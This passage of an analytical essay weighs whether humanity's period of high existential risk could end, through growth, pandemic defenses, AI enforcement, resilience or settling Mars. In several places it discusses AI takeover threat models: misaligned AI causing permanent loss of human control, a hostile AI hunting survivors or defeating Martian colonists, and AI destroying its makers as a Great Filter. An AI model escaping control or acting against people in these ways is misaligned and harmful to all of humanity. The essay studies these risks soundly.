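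Background risk is the risk from everything an action does not address. Preventing an engineered pandemic saves humanity's future only if nothing else soon destroys it. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1%. They assumed that, without a biological extinction, Earth would have a population of ten billion for another million years. One of their three estimates of biological risk was between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000 per century, which meant the program would save a year of human life for every $18 to $50 spent. Thorstad recalculated the cost with other existential risks included.

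| Total existential risk per century | Program cuts biological risk in every century | Program cuts it in this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |
| 1% | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |

He estimates that the best global health programs save a year of life for about $100. If the risk stayed at 20%, protection against pandemics would therefore be far less cost-effective than those programs, although many governments would still pay $20,000 for a year of life.

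A time of perils reverses this result. Suppose a program reduces a biological risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, but only in this century. If the total risk stays at 20% per century, the program costs $50,000 per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, the cost falls to about $50. The two cases differ only in the risk after the next two centuries, about which nobody has direct evidence.

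Low risk alone would not guarantee a large future. Thorstad cites a projection that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. He also examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending to prevent extinction does more good than spending on global health only if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad slowed the expansion so that each settlement had a thousand years to grow before sending people to the next star, the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

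### Clancy's biological time of perils

Clancy weighed the benefits of faster science against its dangers using a version of the time of perils limited to biology. In this version, new knowledge at some point lets many more people engineer deadly viruses, and the yearly risk of a disaster jumps. Faster science makes that jump happen sooner.

In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If the new dangers could kill many people but not end civilization, faster science would be worthwhile as long as they killed less than about 0.15% of the population each year, or about 12 million people today. Clancy argues that the best forecasts are well below that. It is unclear whether faster science is worthwhile because the dangers might also end civilization, and experts and superforecasters disagree about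 how likely that is.

The result also depends on what would end the danger. Suppose the danger would begin in 2040 and end in 2060, when advanced AI, developed separately from academic science, would provide a reliable defense. Speeding up biology by a year would then lengthen the dangerous period from 20 years to 21. If the defense came from biology itself, both dates would come a year earlier and the period would still last 20 years. Faster science would make humanity safer overall only if it brought the defense forward by more than the danger.

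The tournament forecasts that Clancy uses are weak evidence that the danger might pass. The experts' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. These figures imply a risk of about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050, but only about 0.05% a year between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' figures imply a much smaller fall, from about 0.06% to 0.05%. The evidence is weak because the median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people, and because a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity is far less severe than extinction.

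### Whether our time could be so special

If humanity has a long future, a time of perils would put people alive today in a very unusual position. MacAskill argues that we should be suspicious of any reasoning that leads to this conclusion. He asks whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live, measuring influence by how much good we can do by spending resources directly.

His argument begins with the self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. A guest who learns that the host secretly admires 4 of the 20 guests at a party should put the chance of being one of them at 20%. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion before we consider any evidence, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a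 row. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

Strong evidence can overcome even a very low starting probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet people rightly believe the order they see dealt. But if the cards come out in perfect order, it is more likely that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks a claim to live at the most important time in history is similarly "fishy", because biased reasoning would be a better explanation for the claim than its truth. To raise the probability from one in 100 million to one in ten, we would need evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a clinical trial result that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, that factor is about three.

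MacAskill concedes that the present is verifiably unusual in some ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, and the economy is growing extremely fast. Such growth can't last long, because even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. People who live during this brief period are also more likely than others to discover a decisive technology. He thinks this makes it plausible that the most influential people live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now.

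Ord proposed starting instead from a statistical rule called the Jeffreys prior, which gives earlier people a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill replied that the results depend heavily on which group of people we compare ourselves with, and that the rule would have led us to expect that the most influential people lived in the past.

MacAskill's other argument is that knowledge and moral understanding will probably keep improving, so our descendants may be able to use our money better than we can. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, accepted slavery, and knew nothing about most existential risks. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to try to improve the distant future directly. Our descendants would also have much more money to use, because at a real return of 5% a year it would grow about 17,000-fold in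 two centuries.

This argument is more persuasive about most charitable spending than about spending to prevent extinction, because money saved for the 23rd century is useless if nobody is alive to spend it.

### Mogensen's replies and the doomsday argument

MacAskill's tiny probabilities depend on his assumption that humanity will have a long future. Mogensen calculated the probability without that assumption. If N is the number of people, in millions, who are alive today or still to come, a person's starting probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, that possibility alone makes the probability at least 1 in 77,000, about 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

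This reply shows that the argument is not a good reason to ignore extinction risk. It is a weaker answer for anyone who expects humanity to survive, because our position would still be extraordinary in a future with a trillion trillion people.

Mogensen also doubts the argument from the trend. If influence has risen throughout history, then we are the most influential people so far, and the self-sampling assumption would have made that unlikely too. And MacAskill tracks only how much good people could do by spending directly. Suppose a dollar spent directly does ten times as much good now as it did in 1900, but a dollar invested also does ten times as much good. Then the rise in direct influence would be no reason to wait.

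In an earlier paper, Mogensen drew a more alarming conclusion from similar premises. He began with the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that we are 95% confident of the larger number. About 60 billion people were born before us. A person chosen at random from everyone who will ever live is 1,000 times more likely to have our place in the birth order if the total is 100 billion. Taking this into account lowers our confidence in the larger number from 95% to about 2%, and early extinction becomes almost certain.

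Most philosophers reject this argument. A common objection is that we are more likely to exist at all if more people ever live, which cancels the shift towards a small total. Mogensen accepts that the original argument fails but thinks a version based on our importance survives. If 10 billion people live through the time of perils and can affect whether humanity survives it, they make up 10% of everyone who ever lives if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Learning that we are among these people should therefore shift the odds towards extinction by a factor of 1,000. In his view, the objection cannot cancel this shift, because we have already used it to cancel the evidence from our place in time, and we cannot infer our importance from our place in time.

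We could avoid the conclusion by supposing that the danger never ends, so that our situation is ordinary. This is hardly reassuring, since a constant risk of 15% per century gives a better than 99% chance of extinction within 3,000 years. We could instead suppose, as MacAskill does, that we have misjudged the evidence and the present is not very dangerous. Mogensen leans towards the view that we have almost no power to affect humanity's survival and so are not important.

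If Mogensen is right, f is close to zero for anything people could do, and reducing existential risk might have little value even if the danger is about to end. But he reaches this view by reasoning about random samples of people, not by examining what people have managed to do. The Montreal Protocol shows that a few thousand scientists, officials and diplomats could change the whole planet's atmosphere. Ozone loss was probably never an existential risk, so the protocol does not prove that people can prevent extinction, but it is direct evidence that they are not powerless against global dangers.

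## What could lower the risk on Earth

Three developments might end the dangerous period without anyone leaving the planet. Greater wealth might make people willing to pay for safety, new technology might protect them, and powerful AI might restrain rival governments better than treaties have so far.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

People tend to spend a larger share of their income on health and safety as they get richer, because a second car adds less to their lives than the first did, while a longer life becomes more worth having. Economists have used this idea to explain why pollution often rises when a country industrializes and falls once it is rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2019) applied the same idea to existential risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

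In the model, workers and scientists produce either consumption goods or safety goods, which range from pollution controls and secure laboratories to treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. If C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods, the hazard rate is

δC^ε H^(−β),

where δ sets the overall level of risk, ε measures how strongly consumption raises it, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, doubling consumption doubles the risk, and it takes four times as many safety goods to bring the risk back down.

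Suppose first that society always devotes the same share of its resources to safety, so C and H grow together. If β is larger than ε, the risk falls towards zero as the economy grows. If the two are equal, the risk stays constant and a catastrophe is eventually certain. If ε is larger, the risk keeps rising.

But the share need not stay the same. Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person consumes more. If γ is 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the benefit of another dollar to a quarter. Someone who consumes four times the level at which life is barely worth living would then value an extra year of life at three times their yearly consumption, and someone who consumes eight times that level would value it at seven times theirs. The second person consumes twice as much but would pay nearly five times as much for the extra year. This holds even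 for selfish and impatient people, so the mechanism doesn't depend on humanity acquiring Ord's civilizational virtues.

If γ is high enough, the risk falls to zero when safety goods reduce risk at least as strongly as consumption raises it, meaning that ε is no larger than β. If ε is moderately larger, the risk first rises and then falls, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve. If ε is much larger and new discoveries quickly become harder to make, no amount of spending can prevent an eventual catastrophe. Nobody can measure ε or β directly, because no existential catastrophe has happened.

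### Whether faster growth is safer

In December 2025, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell published a newer version of the argument, *Existential Risk and Growth*. They start from the fact that dangerous technologies already exist, so halting technological growth is not safe. Growth can lower the risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to want more safety sooner. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

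Part of this result comes from spending less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through two levels before it reaches a safe one. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% at the first level and 0.4% at the second, and each level lasts 50 years. The chance of a catastrophe along the way is about 22%. If technology advances twice as fast, each level lasts 25 years and the chance falls to about 12%. If technology stops at the first level, the yearly risk stays at 0.1%, but the cumulative chance of a catastrophe passes 22% after about 250 years and keeps rising towards certainty.

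People alive at the start might still prefer the slower path, because doubling the pace raises the risk over the first 50 years from about 5% to 12%. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, the economist Chad Jones finds that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, although people might accept more risk if AI could lengthen their lives.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) simulated the whole risk curve in an earlier version of their paper. They assumed a risk of 0.1% a year today and found about a 65% chance that humanity survives indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raised that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose inputs that put the peak in risk about 25 years from the present, so that date is not a forecast. The risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year. At that rate, the risk would take roughly 1,800 years to reach 0.01%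 per century, far longer than the few centuries Ord has in mind. If AI made growth ten times as fast, the fall would take about a tenth as long.

Survival in this model also requires γ to be above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the yearly risk halves each time the elapsed time doubles. This decline is too slow to keep the sum of all future yearly risks finite, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. Economists' central estimates of γ are around 1.5.

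All of this concerns state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology. Transition risk comes from developing a new one, such as by switching on an AI system that nobody fully understands. If ten experiments each carry a 1% risk, the total is about 10% whether they take ten years or a hundred. But rushing raises the total if it makes each experiment more dangerous.

Suppose that at today's pace humanity would face about 10 percentage points of state risk and 5 of transition risk before reaching safety. Moving x times as fast divides the state risk by x. If each step becomes more dangerous in proportion to the speed, moving faster also multiplies the transition risk by x. The total, 10/x + 5x, is smallest at about 1.4 times today's pace. With 5 points of state risk and 10 of transition risk, the best pace is about 0.7 times today's.

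If there is any state risk, the best pace is therefore above zero, as a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, explains. That rules out a permanent halt, but it doesn't show that the world should speed up. 2PM nevertheless concluded that slowing down usually makes disaster more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner had warned in 2024 that their argument was not a case against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

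The result also assumes that growth speeds up the dangers and the safeguards together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve at a fixed pace, however fast other technology advances. A society can then survive indefinitely only if its technology advances slowly enough, and otherwise it is certain to destroy itself. AI may fit this example better than the main model if its abilities grow within months while laws take years.

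People disagree about how much state risk exists today. In the discussion beneath *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the forum post that introduced the original model, one reader used Ord's figures to estimate that stopping growth immediately would cut the risk from nearly 20% per century to between 0.3% and 4%, because nobody would build the most dangerous technologies. Trammell replied that Ord's figure mostly reflects technologies that do not exist yet. If the present risk were 1% per century, he guessed, a halt would lower it only to about 0.8%, because nuclear arsenals and other existing dangers would remain. The two views are compatible. A halt might avoid most of the danger Ord expects this century, but even a permanent risk of 0.3% per century would give humanity only about 33,000 more years on average.

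### Rivalry among the rich

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's model one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But he points out that people who consider the risk high mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, which depend on technology much more than on consumption. The newer model answers part of this objection by having more advanced technology directly raise the risk. It still assumes that a society can reduce the risk by holding consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. That is plausible for pollution, but for an AI system far more capable than people, nobody knows whether any amount of money would currently be enough.

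In both models, a single planner also decides for everyone. Carl Shulman, who researches AI and existential risk, objects that this leaves out nearly all of the problem. In a comment quoted in the same forum discussion, he argues that such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear bombs and would have prepared well enough after the SARS outbreak to stop COVID-19. Governments buy weapons because they fear being conquered, and they would have the same fear if they were ten times richer.

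More money could even intensify the rivalry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, companies race above a certain market size even though building AGI has a negative expected value.

Actual spending on reducing existential risk is far from what a single planner would choose. Ord estimated that people spent about $100 million specifically on this in 2020, around a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulation. They argue that slowing technology would lower total risk only if the failure of policy were severe and lasting. Shulman argues that rivalry between states may be that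 kind of failure.

Wealth will probably buy better protection against local dangers, but countries also need enforceable agreements to protect against global ones. Rich countries cleaned up smoke, which harms the people who pay for the cleanup, long before they began to cut carbon dioxide, which harms everyone.

### Defenses that work before anyone knows the danger

Some defenses work against many diseases, including new ones. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage from airports and cities and look for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common. If cases double every week, discovering an outbreak four weeks earlier leaves one-sixteenth as many cases to contain.

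Ventilation, filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light can slow an outbreak by removing or disabling germs before people breathe them in. To make the outbreak shrink, measures must prevent more than two-thirds of infections if each case would otherwise infect three people, and more than 90% if each would infect ten. Cleaner air does little against diseases that spread by touch, water or insects.

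Vaccines are more specific and take longer. Researchers designed one COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of cutting this to 100 days. If cases doubled every week, they would still grow more than 16,000-fold in that time, so other measures would have to slow the disease first.

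Food reserves and shelters protect people after prevention has failed. A kilogram of grain contains about 3,500 calories. Feeding 8.2 billion people 2,000 calories a day for a year would take about 1.7 billion tonnes, which would cost more than $400 billion at $250 a tonne, before storage. Feeding 10,000 people in shelters for ten years would take about 21,000 tonnes, costing roughly $5 million. Keeping enough people alive to prevent extinction is therefore far cheaper than preventing a famine. Shelters also need power, clean water and people who will stay inside before they know a disaster is coming. They would offer little protection from a hostile AI that could search for survivors.

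Bostrom and others recommend differential technological development, which means developing defenses before the dangerous technologies they protect against. If both arrived earlier or later by the same amount, the world would be exposed for just as long.

The mathematician John von Neumann wrote that invention is hardly separable from the science beneath it, and that banning technology went against the whole ethos of the industrial age. Clancy, who quotes him, still thinks a few years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close.

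### When a defense is also a weapon

Safety research can create dangers. Thorstad uses the example of asteroid deflection, since a technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Ord and others who worry about existential risk advise against developing this technology, because armies and mining companies would probably use it too.

The chance that an asteroid at least 5 kilometers wide will hit the Earth is below 1 in 50,000 per century. Someone with a perfect deflection system could also steer such an asteroid into the Earth, by malice or by mistake, so the system would make people safer only if the chance of that were lower. Such a system is still far off. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 meters wide and changed its orbit, but a 5-kilometer asteroid of the same density would be about 30,000 times as heavy.

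Thorstad concludes that moving workers and scientists into safety work may not reduce risk nearly as much as Aschenbrenner's model implies. But asteroids are a very small part of the total risk, and many defenses, such as air filters, are hard to misuse. Like asteroid deflection, experiments that make a virus more dangerous in order to prepare a vaccine are easier to misuse.

### Powerful AI as a stabilizer

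Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, but does not examine the argument. Shulman defended the idea in a 2022 online reply to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He listed several reasons why the risk could approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. Rich and technically advanced societies could withstand any natural disaster. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilization could stop any disease, and neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter. Small, versatile factories would let any region rebuild its industry. People might settle in space. Well-aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI systems could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thought it more likely than not that the world would reach such a state.

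Most of these reasons explain how people could survive disasters, but enforcement by AI might also stop anyone from inventing a danger that overcomes the other defenses.

One way to lower the risk is to create a single authority that can manage existential risks for the whole world. Bostrom calls such an authority a singleton. It could be a world government or an AI system, and it would have no rivals to race against. Another way is to make treaties between independent states easier to enforce. Two rival governments could jointly train an AI inspector, check that neither had given it secret instructions, and let copies of it examine each other's laboratories. Governments often refuse human inspectors because the inspectors may learn military secrets. An AI inspector could report only whether it had found a banned weapon and then delete everything else it had seen.

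But each government would have to be sure that the AI inspector had the agreed goals, and nobody can yet verify this reliably. A mistake in a system that polices the whole world would also affect everyone at once. AI could end the time of perils in this way only if people first survived the risk from unaligned AI, which Ord considers the greatest existential risk.

Taking the risk of AI could still be worthwhile. By Ord's figures, AI carries a 10% risk this century, and all other dangers together carry about 9%. If those other dangers continued at 9% per century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of surviving a hundred centuries. If AI instead brought a single 10% risk and then cut all risk to 0.01% per century, the chance would be about 89%, and most of the remaining danger would fall in the transition to AI.

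Waiting could be safer than hurrying. A ten-year delay would add about 0.9% of risk from other dangers, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced AI risk from 10% to 9%. Whether it did would depend on how people used the time.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this question using a much more dangerous scenario, based on the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything within 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Slowing down alone leaves each advance just as dangerous and adds months of exposure to existing models.

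Gan's alternative is for a company to put all its computing power into safety research first, then develop its models at the pace originally planned. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts development a year late can keep to that pace with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Even at the lowest research productivity for which this plan satisfies Gan's limits on risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose about 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

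The scenario assumes that a company using all its computing power for safety research could halve the danger about every three months. Nobody has measured this, and if safety research is much less productive, the plan fails. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers another reason to wait: harms may be harder to reduce once a technology is widely used.

### Resilience and institutional reform

Other researchers doubt that one technology will either destroy the world or make it safe. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how quickly people and organizations change. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence will overcome every practical obstacle.

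Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find faster ways to test drugs. The researchers want to reform such institutions rather than simply protect them from change or wait for AI to make them irrelevant. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but reject preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

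They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. Aligning a few companies' models would then not be enough, because someone else could misuse or alter another model. They therefore favor many kinds of defense and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Sewage monitoring, clean air and food reserves all fit this approach, and none requires people to trust a single authority.

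The main weakness of this approach is that harm may spread faster than reform. Attackers don't need the kind of approval that a hospital needs before it can use a new drug. They face other obstacles, such as the need for laboratory skills, but AI may weaken these. Organizations also don't always adopt AI slowly where failure would be most serious. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is quickly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

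Resilience might also leave too much risk for a very long future. Suppose one threat capable of ending humanity arises each century, and three independent defenses each have an 80% chance of stopping it. The remaining risk is 0.8% per century, which gives humanity about 12,500 years on average. Six such defenses would bring the risk below 0.01% per century, but only if their failures were independent. A hostile AI might get past several of them at once.

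## Whether settling other planets would end the danger

Sagan thought that measures to protect people on a single planet, such as treaties, vaccines and food reserves, could not be enough in the long run. He wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring" to stay alive.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, called Earth a single point of failure, meaning a part whose breakdown stops the whole system, in the prospectus for its 2026 stock sale, quoted in Pakaluk's *Read the Prospectus*. The company argued that natural disasters large enough to cause extinction will happen at some point over millions of years. That is a good reason to settle other planets eventually, but not to hurry, because natural risk is very low in any one century. To end the time of perils, settlements would have to protect people from human-made dangers within a few centuries.

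Gottlieb argues in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* that a settlement on Mars could help with some existential risks. Ian Stoner had objected that people would take war and environmental destruction with them. Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars too. Ćirković adds in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that all life on Earth forms one system, and that a single copy of anything is more fragile than several.

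### Independent and shared dangers

Suppose two settlements each face a 1% chance of destruction in a century, from unrelated causes. The chance that both are destroyed in that century is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With a third settlement facing the same independent risk, the chance that all three are destroyed falls to 1 in a million.

Over longer periods, this benefit depends on survivors resettling a planet after a disaster kills everyone there. If they always do so within a century, humanity on two planets lasts about 10,000 centuries on average. If they never do, it lasts only about 150, because everyone depends on one planet after the first disaster.

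A common-cause risk is a danger that could destroy several settlements at once. Let c be the chance that such a danger destroys all of them, and let p be the chance that any one settlement otherwise perishes from causes of its own. With n settlements, the chance of losing everyone is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

Adding settlements shrinks pⁿ quickly but leaves c unchanged. For example, suppose Earth faces Ord's one-in-six risk over a century, and nine-tenths of that risk comes from catastrophes that would also reach Mars. Then c is 15% and p is about 2%. A Mars settlement with the same local risk as Earth would lower the total risk from 16.7% to just over 15%. Even a hundred such settlements would not lower it below 15%.

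Even a small risk shared by both planets would greatly shorten humanity's future. If the two planets that resettle each other also faced a 0.1% chance per century of a disaster that destroyed both, the average length of that future would fall from 10,000 centuries to about 900.

A settlement that needs spare parts from Earth shares nearly all of Earth's dangers, since any disaster that stops the supply ships for long enough will kill the settlers too.

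### Which dangers distance would stop

Ord's estimates show roughly how much of the risk a settlement would share, assuming that it could already survive alone.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for a century | Whether distance would help |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics | 1 in 5,000 together | Almost completely |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | Yes, unless a war spread to Mars |
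| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Partly |
| Permanent tyranny and other known human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | Perhaps |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | Unknown |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Very little |

The dangers in the first two rows make up less than 2% of the total risk. If the distance between planets removed all of them and half the risk from engineered pandemics, about nine-tenths of the total would remain.

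In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that settlements could greatly reduce natural risk and might help with climate change, but not that they would soon do much about AI or bioterrorism. He doubts that a machine able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He also doubts that terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth would be unable to get their pathogen to another planet.

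His objection is weaker for disease than for AI. The voyage to Mars takes six to nine months, according to DW, so most infections would become obvious before a ship landed. An attacker would need a disease that stayed hidden for months, or an accomplice who could make the pathogen on Mars. The Moon is only a few days away, so it would offer much less protection. An outbreak would also spread quickly inside sealed habitats, and a disease that killed the few crops in the greenhouses could starve the settlers.

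Software could reach Mars much faster than a disease, because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there. Settlers would probably use AI to run their air supply and factories, and the models would probably come from Earth. SpaceX, which wants to build the refuge, is also developing AI, the technology Ord considers most dangerous. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that the company acquired Musk's AI business, xAI, in February 2026.

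Distance might make it harder for a dictator on Earth to rule Mars. But Gottlieb notes that life in a space settlement could encourage authoritarian rule, and whoever controlled the air supply would have great power over everyone else.

### What a settlement would need to survive alone

A self-sufficient settlement has to replace everything that wears out and raise enough children to maintain its population. Gottlieb cites an estimate that about 5,000 people would be enough for the long term. In 2020, the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 might be enough, based on the hours of work that survival would require.

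Neither population could run modern industry. A machine that prints the most advanced computer chips contains about 100,000 parts from hundreds of specialized suppliers. Settlers could use simpler electronics and store spare chips, but if they could not make replacements, their stocks would limit how long they could live without Earth.

Settlers would also need air, water and food. The crew of the International Space Station recovers about 98% of its water but gets nearly all its food from Earth. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse complex in Arizona, for two years. Soil microbes used up so much oxygen that its share of the air fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more.

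Settlers on Mars would not need to recycle everything, because they could get water from ice and oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the air. In tests between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen this way, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours.

Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity. Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity, and the Moon about 17%. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from freeze-dried sperm that spent almost six years in orbit, and have grown mouse embryos there for four days. These experiments cover only the earliest stages of reproduction, and no mammal is known to have both conceived and given birth in space. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon in 1972.

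Gottlieb suggests that if pregnancy required Earth's gravity, settlers could build rotating "reproduction centers" in orbit around Mars. A station turning twice a minute would have to be about 450 meters across to produce that gravity at its rim. If children also needed Earth's gravity to grow up healthy, families might have to live there for years.

Gottlieb uses a 30% chance of success as a conservative estimate for a Mars colony, but he does not calculate it. If the estimate is right, the expected reduction in risk in the earlier example falls from about 1.6 percentage points to about 0.5.

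However, a settlement could help before it was fully self-sufficient. A reader of Matthew Rendall's essay *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that a settlement would only have to outlast a disaster such as a nuclear winter and then send people back to Earth. Ten years of spare parts might be enough, if the settlers also had working ships and fuel.

### SpaceX's plans

In February 2026, Musk said SpaceX would concentrate on a city on the Moon that could expand by itself (邱, 2026, *先造月球城市，后建火星城市，马斯克的设想能否如愿？*). He thought it would take about ten years, compared with more than 20 for a city on Mars. Ships can leave for Mars only once every 26 months, but they can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive two days later. Builders on the Moon could therefore correct mistakes much faster.

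The Moon would be a worse refuge, though. It has almost no atmosphere and very little carbon or nitrogen, and its day lasts about four weeks. It is also much easier to reach from Earth, which would help attackers as well as builders.

In July, Musk gave a more ambitious timetable, reported by the Chinese news site TMTPost in *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. SpaceX would send the first cargo to the Moon and Mars by the end of 2026, astronauts to the Moon within two or three years and people to Mars within five. The Moon would have a self-sufficient city within ten years, and thousands of people would have gone to Mars within 10 to 12. *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that he also hoped to take tens of thousands of people to the Moon within a decade. He admitted that this was an outrageous number when only about a dozen people had ever been there. In August,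 he told investors about plans for satellite factories on the Moon, according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*.

There are good reasons to expect delays in reaching Mars. In 2017, Musk hoped to land cargo there in 2022 and send people in 2024. Starship, the rocket meant for these missions, has reached orbit, but Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, writes that it still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars. If SpaceX misses the launch window at the end of 2026, the next one comes about two years later. DW describes a slower plan, with the first uncrewed voyages by 2030.

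Musk's stated goal is a million people on Mars. A settlement of 5,000 that grew by 2% a year would take almost 270 years to reach that number, so most of the million would have to come from Earth. Moving a million people at 100 per ship would take 10,000 flights. There are about nine launch windows in 20 years, so to move everyone in that time, more than 1,000 ships would have to leave in each window, not counting those that carried only cargo.

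Musk has a financial reason to try. Part of his pay depends on a permanent Mars colony with at least a million inhabitants and on SpaceX reaching a market value of $7.5 trillion (Condon 2026, *‘We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs’*). City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes a finance professor who worries that SpaceX may squander its profits on sending people to Mars. Other shareholders could do little about it, because Musk was expected to hold about 82% of the votes, according to the prospectus. But a plan that depends heavily on one person might not outlive him. Gottlieb points to President Nixon, who canceled the Apollo program after his predecessors had committed the country to it.

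### Whether settlement would come in time

Suppose Ord's one-in-six risk is spread evenly over a century and a self-sufficient settlement is ready after 50 years. By then, half the risk has passed. If the settlement removes a tenth of the remaining risk, it lowers the century's risk by less than one percentage point.

Settling other planets would help even less if the worst danger came early. Amodei's "country of geniuses" may arrive within a couple of years, whereas Musk allowed more than 20 years for a city on Mars. AI might speed up building settlements by designing equipment and controlling robots, but by then people would already have created the AI they most needed protection from.

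Michael Garrett bases his proposal that AI is the Great Filter on the same problem. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) assumes that other civilizations arise in our galaxy and develop AI early in their technical history. Software advances faster than space travel, so AI may surpass and destroy its makers before they have stable settlements on several planets. Garrett suggests that technical civilizations typically last less than 200 years, so few would exist at any one time and astronomers could easily have missed them all.

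The main objection is that AI might itself spread through space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives this some support, arguing that once a civilization has AI and automated industry, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least a few quiet probes. These might be too small for us to notice, which would explain the silence without any catastrophe. For AI catastrophe to explain the silence, AI would also have to destroy even civilizations that developed it slowly or settled other planets first. Another possible explanation is that life is rare. The order of events that worries Garrett is still plausible for humanity, because AI is clearly advancing faster than space settlement.

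Gottlieb argues against waiting for a specific threat before settling other planets, just as nobody should wait until they are dying to buy health insurance. This is a good reason to start early if the danger is an asteroid that might appear in 200 years, but settlement would still be too slow to protect people from AI in the next few decades.

### Settlements that cut themselves off

Rendall accepts that many settlements would remain vulnerable, but doubts that all of them would. Some people would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact with other planets. A hostile AI could not send itself by radio to people who had no receiver switched on. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of isolating themselves successfully, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%.

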